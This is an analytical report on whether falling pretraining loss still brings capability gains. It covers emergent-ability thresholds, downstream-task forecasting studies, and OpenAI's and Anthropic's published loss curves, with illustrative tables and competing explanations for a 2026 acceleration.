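In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a language model's abilities depend on the loss itself. They trained models of several sizes on different amounts of the same text, with the same tokenizer and type of network. Models with the same loss scored about the same on other tasks, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

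Du and colleagues found that on some tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved as it fell further. The same reduction in loss could therefore bring no visible gain above that threshold and a large gain below it. Schaeffer and colleagues had traced many sudden jumps in test scores to all-or-nothing scoring, but Du and colleagues still found thresholds with continuous scores.

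The thresholds support the idea that a small further reduction in loss can bring a new ability. But researchers can locate a threshold only after some models have crossed it, so they can't tell from the known thresholds how many more there are. A model whose loss is still above a threshold may also be making progress that the test cannot detect, as the small Delphi models were on GSM8K.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured how well about 30 public models compressed recent web pages, code and mathematical papers, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area, the average score rose almost in a straight line as compression improved, with a correlation of about 0.95. The models came from many organizations, so the relationship did not depend on a single training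 recipe.

Average performance across many tasks can rise in a straight line as loss falls even if each task improves suddenly, because different tasks can become possible at different losses. In Hutter's and Michaud's theories of scaling, a smooth curve is similarly the sum of many all-or-nothing steps.

The straight line counts against the critics' claim that loss has little to do with ability. It also counts against the claim that the last reductions are worth the most, because equal reductions in loss bring equal gains. In the invented series of models from the start of the report, successive tenfold increases in compute lowered the loss by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If every 0.1 is worth four points, the average score rises by 32, 16, 8 and 4 points, so returns to compute diminish in benchmark scores exactly as they do in loss.

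### When a small reduction is worth more

Krajewski and colleagues forecast accuracy directly from compute, without using the loss, by fitting a power law to −log(Q), where Q is accuracy. Other forecasters, including the developers of Llama 3, had first predicted an intermediate quantity from compute, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, and then predicted accuracy from that. Krajewski and colleagues avoided the intermediate step because, they argue, errors in the first prediction carry over into the second. They trained 130 models, and their main fit used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For the larger models held out of the fit, the average error ranged from half a percentage point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K.

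Combining this formula with a scaling law for loss shows how small reductions in loss could bring large gains. The next table is an illustration, not a result from the study. It uses the losses of the invented models, starts at 10% accuracy, and assumes that each tenfold increase in compute halves both −log(Q) and the reducible loss.

| Compute | Loss | Accuracy | Gain in points | Points gained per 0.1 reduction in loss |
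|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 10% | – | – |
| 10 | 2.8 | 32% | 22 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 56% | 25 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 75% | 19 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 87% | 12 | 11.6 |

A 0.1 reduction in loss adds more than four times as many points in the last step as in the first. But the gain from each tenfold increase in compute peaks at 25 points and then falls to 12, because the reductions in loss shrink faster than the points gained per unit of loss increase. The results for these five models are therefore consistent both with the claim that small reductions in loss still bring large gains and with the claim that returns to compute are diminishing.

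Real tasks may not follow this pattern. Each benchmark has its own exponent, and the balance between the two effects depends on how that exponent compares with the one for the loss.

### Why the studies of downstream tasks disagree

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They found a simple curve linking a model's loss to its score on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse as loss decreased, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically, or showed no trend.

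The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a large collection of web text, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. They compared the models on CoQA, which tests questions asked in conversation. Among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama did better, but among models with the same loss on computer code, those trained on C4 did better. Loss on one kind of text can therefore be a poor guide to an ability that depends on another kind.

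The details of the test also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in another group's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's results showed no trend, apparently because their models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

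These results seem to conflict with those of Krajewski and colleagues because the two teams ran different tests. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy from compute in models that shared a training recipe. Lourie and colleagues tested whether loss could explain the scores of models trained on different texts, which is harder because such models may have learned different things even when their average loss is the same.

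The choice of tasks and models also affects the results. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks and excluded from the main fit every model that scored within five percentage points of chance. Near chance, random variation can hide a small improvement, and a task that models learn abruptly appears to have no trend. Excluding those models is reasonable when forecasting a task that smaller models can already do a little, but it removes many of the cases that are hardest to forecast.

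The two teams also counted different outcomes as success. Krajewski and colleagues used a formula in which accuracy can rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and treated sudden rises as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate. Some of the 28 irregular tasks therefore did improve as the loss fell. The 39% figure measures how often a straight-line forecast would work, so it doesn't mean that lower loss is useless on the other 61%.

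Averages are easier to predict than single tasks, so a forecaster can know that the next model will score higher overall without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do. Gadre and colleagues successfully predicted the average error on 17 of the tasks, chosen because small models already did better than chance on them. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI also successfully predicted GPT-4's average performance on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

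### Models with the same loss and different abilities

All these studies of language compare models before reinforcement learning. Companies usually release models after it, when the link between loss and ability is much weaker. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on 4 December. He calls the loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss is a property of the pretrained model, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

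The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measured the loss on its own code, so the GPT models' losses cannot be compared with the Claude models'.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
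| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Across the three Claude models, the score rose by 10.5 points while the loss stayed the same to three decimal places. Anthropic's scores for OpenAI's models look about right, given that Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on its own index.

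GPT-4.5 is the most informative case, because it supports both sides. It has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Epoch AI's index, so loss is a poor way to rank finished models. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, since neither it nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5's loss is only 0.028 (about 3%) lower than GPT-4o's, but its score is 10 points higher, which is about the difference between o3-mini and GPT-5. If most of that gain came from pretraining, a small reduction in loss brought a large gain in ability. But GPT-4.5 came out later and probably benefited from other improvements in training, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the lower loss contributed.

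In the newest Claude models, loss and ability have generally improved together. Between Fable 5, released in June 2026, and an unreleased model from November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an unreleased model from August scored 1.6 points lower than Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss (0.238 against 0.243). Anthropic was changing both its pretraining and its reinforcement learning over these months, and their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

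The number of capability points that accompany a given reduction in loss has not been stable either. Cotra and Denain reported that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster, but according to 机器之心, the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much. Recent reductions in loss may be worth less than earlier ones. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have produced most of the earlier gains, in which case crediting them to the small reductions in loss of those years exaggerates what each reduction was worth.

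A developer can also change the loss without changing the finished model's abilities much, for example by altering how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by training on an objective other than predicting the next token. Kaplan worries about this because OpenAI has proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could otherwise be extremely capable.

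### How much improvement happens at a fixed loss

Ivanov's estimate that open-weight models improve about half as fast when perplexity is held fixed comes from 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base version, adjusted for the tokenizer. The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90.

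The best open-weight reasoning models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year. At a fixed perplexity, the rise was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), or about half as much. The other half of the improvement accompanied lower perplexity, which suggests that pretraining still contributed substantially to these models even when reinforcement learning was getting most of the attention.

Toby Ord had objected to OpenAI's figures because recent models train on more code, so a loss measured on code might exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. The main result hardly changed with the choice of text, which suggests that the focus on code makes little difference, at least for open-weight models.

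The estimate leaves out the largest case of ability rising without a matching fall in loss, which is the jump from GPT-4o to o3. That jump came from adding long reasoning, but all 19 models in the estimate reason before answering. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A study that included the switch to reasoning models might attribute a larger share of progress to work outside pretraining.

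A linear formula also gives a given reduction in log-perplexity the same value in points whether the loss starts high or low, so Ivanov's estimate can't show whether the last reductions bring more than the earlier ones. Release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time, including methods that may have nothing to do with reinforcement learning. Ivanov thinks the result is especially uncertain as a guide to how much closed laboratories would improve their models by other means if they could no longer lower perplexity.

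### What would settle the value of further pretraining

Loss therefore predicts the average scores of base models with similar training well, but it is less reliable for particular tasks. It does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, though those gains may depend on pretraining. Raschka says that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that later training lets it use that knowledge. Pachocki similarly thinks that the other methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a better predictor of text.

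If they are right, a better base model should gain more from the same reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI are close to a test of this prediction.

| | Loss of about 0.90 | Loss of about 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| No long reasoning | 127 (GPT-4o) | 137 (GPT-4.5) |
| Long reasoning | 149 (o3) | Not known |

The missing score is for a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reinforcement learning. If the two improvements added up, it would be 159. A higher score would support Pachocki's view and mean that GPT-4.5's pretraining was more valuable than its score suggested. A lower score would mean that pretraining and reinforcement learning provide some of the same gains, so a laboratory could replace some of one with the other. Kaplan expects laboratories to try this if a common limit restricts their pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that a later model, GPT-5.5, has about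 the same loss as GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.5 also had newer reinforcement learning than o3, so its score can't substitute for the missing one.

Even a complete table would show only how much ability a reduction in loss brings, and a claim about diminishing returns also depends on how much compute the reduction took. A reduction of 0.03 that adds ten points is a good return if it took twice the compute, but a poor one if it took a thousand times as much. OpenAI's chart plots the loss against the date, and Raschka would still like to see it plotted against training compute.

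## Whether progress in pretraining has slowed at the leading laboratories

The idea that progress in pretraining has slowed dates from late 2024, when Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at three leading AI companies. Few of the articles that followed made clear whether the pretraining loss, the benchmark scores or the products had disappointed. Outsiders couldn't check whether the loss was higher than the scaling law predicted, because the companies kept it secret.

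OpenAI published its models' losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that OpenAI did so because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes AI companies can use perplexity to coordinate a slowdown.

### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI tested the base versions of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The first two losses below come from overfeed.news and the rest from 机器之心.

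| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Pachocki links these loss levels to what the models could do. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT beside GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99. Groundbreaking mathematics came at a loss of about 0.76, roughly Astra's level.

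The rumors of 2024 had some basis. When Bloomberg's report appeared, GPT-4o's loss was less than 0.01 below that of GPT-4, which was more than a year older. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, still differed little in loss, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models became far more capable over that period, mainly through reinforcement learning and long reasoning. According to OpenAI, chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so the chart leaves out most of that progress.

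Loss can stay flat between releases even if the scaling law holds, because a company may reuse a base model instead of training a new one. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, probably because OpenAI built both on the same base model. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did reach a lower loss. To tell whether its improvement fell short of the scaling law, we would need to know how much compute OpenAI used.

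### How sharp the break in 2026 was

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would have needed about five years to get from GPT-4.5's loss to Astra's at the earlier rate, and about nine months at the later one. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of the fit, so it did not contribute to the acceleration.

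The factor of seven is imprecise because it comes from dividing by the earlier rate, which is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's updated estimate that the loss fell four to ten times faster after the break, depending on how the trend is fitted. If the later rate stays at 0.156, an earlier rate of 0.039 gives a factor of four, and an earlier rate of 0.016 gives a factor of ten. The 13 models may also come from fewer than 13 pretraining runs, and only a handful of the models appeared after the break.

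A single line from 2022 to early 2026 also averages two different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a drop that would take about six months at the 2026 rate. Those models came out at most a year apart, so OpenAI was then improving at least half as fast as in 2026. The long plateau after GPT-4 makes the recent fall look so unusual.

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index, which measure general ability, show no matching acceleration in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores depend on this skill as well as on good prediction. As Techkoll points out, METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

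This could explain how ability rose steadily while the loss did not fall steadily. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models improved by reasoning for longer, with almost no change in loss. If the gains from reasoning shrank in 2026 while those from pretraining grew, an index that reflects both could have kept rising in a straight line. The fast fall in loss would then be real, but it would have replaced another source of progress instead of adding to it.

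### Anthropic's steadier curve

Anthropic's losses are a partial check on whether the pattern is specific to OpenAI. Kaplan cautioned that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The losses below are from 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
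| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic also had a plateau, but a shorter one, from June 2024 to February 2025. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model.

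That comparison favors the unreleased model, because the other models are dated by their release. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, before Fable 5.2 reached customers with nearly the same loss. If the newest model took one to three months to reach customers, the loss would have fallen by between 0.030 and 0.038 a year from April 2026, still clearly faster than before. These data points leave out the models between February 2025 and April 2026, so the faster decline could have begun before April 2026.

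METR also thinks Anthropic's loss has been falling faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. It suggests that part of the difference comes from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. Both companies' losses have kept falling in 2026, but the sevenfold acceleration appears only in OpenAI's curve.

### Whether the measurement produced the break

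Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artifact, because OpenAI measures its models' loss on code and recent models train on more code. A larger share of code in the training mixture could lower that loss considerably without additional compute. In the original Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss caused by limited data is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.28. If code followed this formula separately, quadrupling the amount of code while cutting other text to keep the total constant would reduce that part of the loss on code by 32%. The loss on other text would probably rise.

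Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the break is an artifact, but accepts that it could be. Ivanov's results for open-weight models hardly changed with the kind of text, which is evidence against a large effect in those models, but OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more. OpenAI could test Ord's explanation by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary web text. If the break disappeared, that would mean the models had improved at code in particular. That improvement could still be valuable to a company that sells programming agents. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include.

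The change of tokenizer is a weaker explanation because it came too early, in 2024, when OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.877 in the old tokens, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.033 instead of 0.006. Without a correction, the change would therefore have made the plateau look flatter in 2024 than it was.

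The tokenizer could explain the fall in loss in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed it again, in the opposite direction. A new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 15% more tokens to lower the loss from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to Astra's 0.761 without any improvement in prediction.

OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. Random error is probably a smaller problem than the narrowness of the sample, because every model predicted the same code, and an unusually easy or difficult file would affect all their losses together. If OpenAI trained newer models on other parts of the same codebase, they would learn its libraries and naming habits, which would lower their loss on the held-out files without making them better at predicting anyone else's code. However, private code is less likely than public text to have leaked into training data collected from the web, a common problem with tests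 of language models.

### A delayed increase in scale

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI fell behind its own plans and then caught up. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

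According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing capacity it already had for several larger runs. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were probably five or six months apart. Outsiders usually estimate that a laboratory's largest training run takes three or four months, so there was enough time for a new run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

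If gw is right, the plateau is weak evidence about returns to compute, because a laboratory that does not train larger models cannot find out how well they would perform. But the rapid decline in loss would not show unusually high returns either, because it would include several years of delayed gains. The decline should slow once the backlog is gone. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If the loss continued to fall at the 2026 rate for another year or two, catching up would become a less convincing explanation.

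In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's Mythos cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Anthropic might therefore have made one unusually large increase in training compute, which brought forward gains that would have come later. But price is not a reliable measure of size, and Todd offered this as only one possible explanation for the gains, alongside chance and AI contributing to its own development.

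### Better data

Laboratories can also reduce the loss by choosing better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this contributed between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a public collection of training text and a published recipe for a language model, which covered the network's design, the optimizer and other training choices. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The texts ran from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

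They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text from different years, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute. Comparing losses on any one text would have favored models trained on similar text, so Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, since a simple sum of their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two factors gives a combined effect for the data and recipe of 2025 equal to about 44 times the compute, or a factor of 1.9 per year over the six years.

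The experiment shows that loss or ability can improve a great deal without additional compute, but the result may not apply to the largest models. Its largest runs used a ten-millionth of the compute of today's largest projects, which use on the order of 10²⁶ FLOP. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot. Large models can also learn from mediocre text, and a laboratory that filters too strictly has to repeat the same text many times, which works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

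Patel and Han also think their figure understates the value of better recipes. Many changes to network design did little for small models but let laboratories train large ones without numerical failures, memory shortages or impractical delays. These changes let laboratories use more compute, and an experiment that holds compute fixed cannot measure that benefit.

If progress in pretraining depends heavily on data, as this result suggests, it could stall once developers have collected and filtered the useful text that exists. Laboratories already use models to write training text, but Patel and Han did not test how far this can extend the supply. They note that AI systems might speed up the search for better data, since much of that search consists of training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

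Estimates from leading models suggest faster progress. Ho and colleagues combined their capability scores with data on training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Their estimate includes improvements that Patel and Han excluded, such as reinforcement learning and the laboratories' unpublished methods. It also measures capability rather than loss, so we can't use it to work out how much of OpenAI's fall in loss came from greater efficiency.

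### Better algorithms and the compute behind Claude

Anthropic has said that its recent models needed less compute than outsiders assume. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 10²⁶ is only about five times as much. Todd's guess about Mythos could still be right, because Mythos could be one of the exceptions or could have come after much smaller models.

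According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to rapid improvements in algorithms. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for any training run. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, most of the fall in Claude's loss since 2023 came from using compute better, so it is poor evidence about the value of larger runs.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that increasing computational power drives AI progress over any period of several years, and that researchers mostly discover new algorithms along the way. It adds that algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute", since deep learning is largely an experimental science and experiments are expensive.

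Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it seems, because they are counting different compute. Kaplan's limit applies to one final run. Laboratories also use compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If a laboratory uses ten times as much compute on experiments and finds a method that gives its next model a much lower loss with the same final run, returns to the final run's compute would look infinite, while returns to the laboratory's total compute could be poor. A study of diminishing returns therefore has to specify whether it counts the final run's compute or the laboratory's total.

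### What a chart against compute would add

OpenAI's chart has the date on its horizontal axis, so it combines the effects of any changes a laboratory makes to its compute, data and methods between two dates. It also reflects decisions about when to train. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If Anthropic's loss stays flat early in 2027, the delay may be the reason.

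A made-up example shows how much readers can't tell from the chart. Three laboratories each have a loss of 0.91 in 2023, 0.90 in 2025 and 0.76 in 2026, so their charts of loss by date are identical. Suppose the floor is 0.60 and, as in the original Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss.

| Laboratory | Compute in 2023 | Compute in 2025 | Compute in 2026 | Loss predicted for 2025 | Loss predicted for 2026 |
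|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| C | 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Laboratory A stayed on the scaling law. Its progress plateaued because it hardly increased its compute, much as gw suggests happened at OpenAI. Laboratory B fell well short of the scaling law in 2025, when 30 times the compute brought almost no improvement, and it later fixed whatever had gone wrong. Laboratory C did much better in 2026 than its compute predicted, so its data or algorithms must have improved. Poor returns to scale explain the plateau only at laboratory B.

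If these histories were plotted against compute, a model above the fitted curve would have fallen short of the prediction, and one below it would suggest better methods. To make this comparison, OpenAI would have to publish the compute used in each pretraining run and fit the curve to smaller models trained on the same data with the same recipe. Otherwise, models with better methods would pull the curve down and make the return to compute look higher than it was.

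*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) shows how to separate these effects using data from many models. It starts with the Chinchilla formula, including its floor, and lets the efficiency with which models use parameters and data improve over time. The separation works best when some old models used a lot of compute and some new ones used little. If a laboratory's compute and methods always improve together, as they may have done at OpenAI in 2026, researchers cannot tell from the data how much each contributed. Training a model with an old recipe at the new scale would answer the question, but a laboratory has little reason to pay for a large model it knows will be worse.

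Even if we knew the compute, we could not say how large the improvement was without knowing the floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody has established. The table shows how much of the reducible loss disappeared under three possible floors, using rounded losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for Astra. The last column shows how much compute the fall from GPT-4 to Astra would take if a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss.

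| Assumed floor | Removed from 0.99 to 0.91 | Removed from 0.91 to 0.76 | Reducible loss left at 0.76 | Compute needed from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% | 0.76 | 3.3 times |
| 0.60 | 21% | 48% | 0.16 | 81 times |
| 0.70 | 28% | 71% | 0.06 | 4,100 times |

The fall of 0.15 since GPT-4 could therefore be a small part of the possible improvement or most of it. The compute column exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because laws fitted without a floor usually have smaller exponents. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the first row would require 37 times the compute instead of 3.3 times.

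The floor also limits how long the recent pace can last. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, Astra's successors would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.60 in about a year. OpenAI expects to train models with losses between 0.68 and 0.70, so it must believe the floor is below 0.68. Its unreleased model has reached 0.732, and at METR's rate a further drop of 0.05 would take only about four months.
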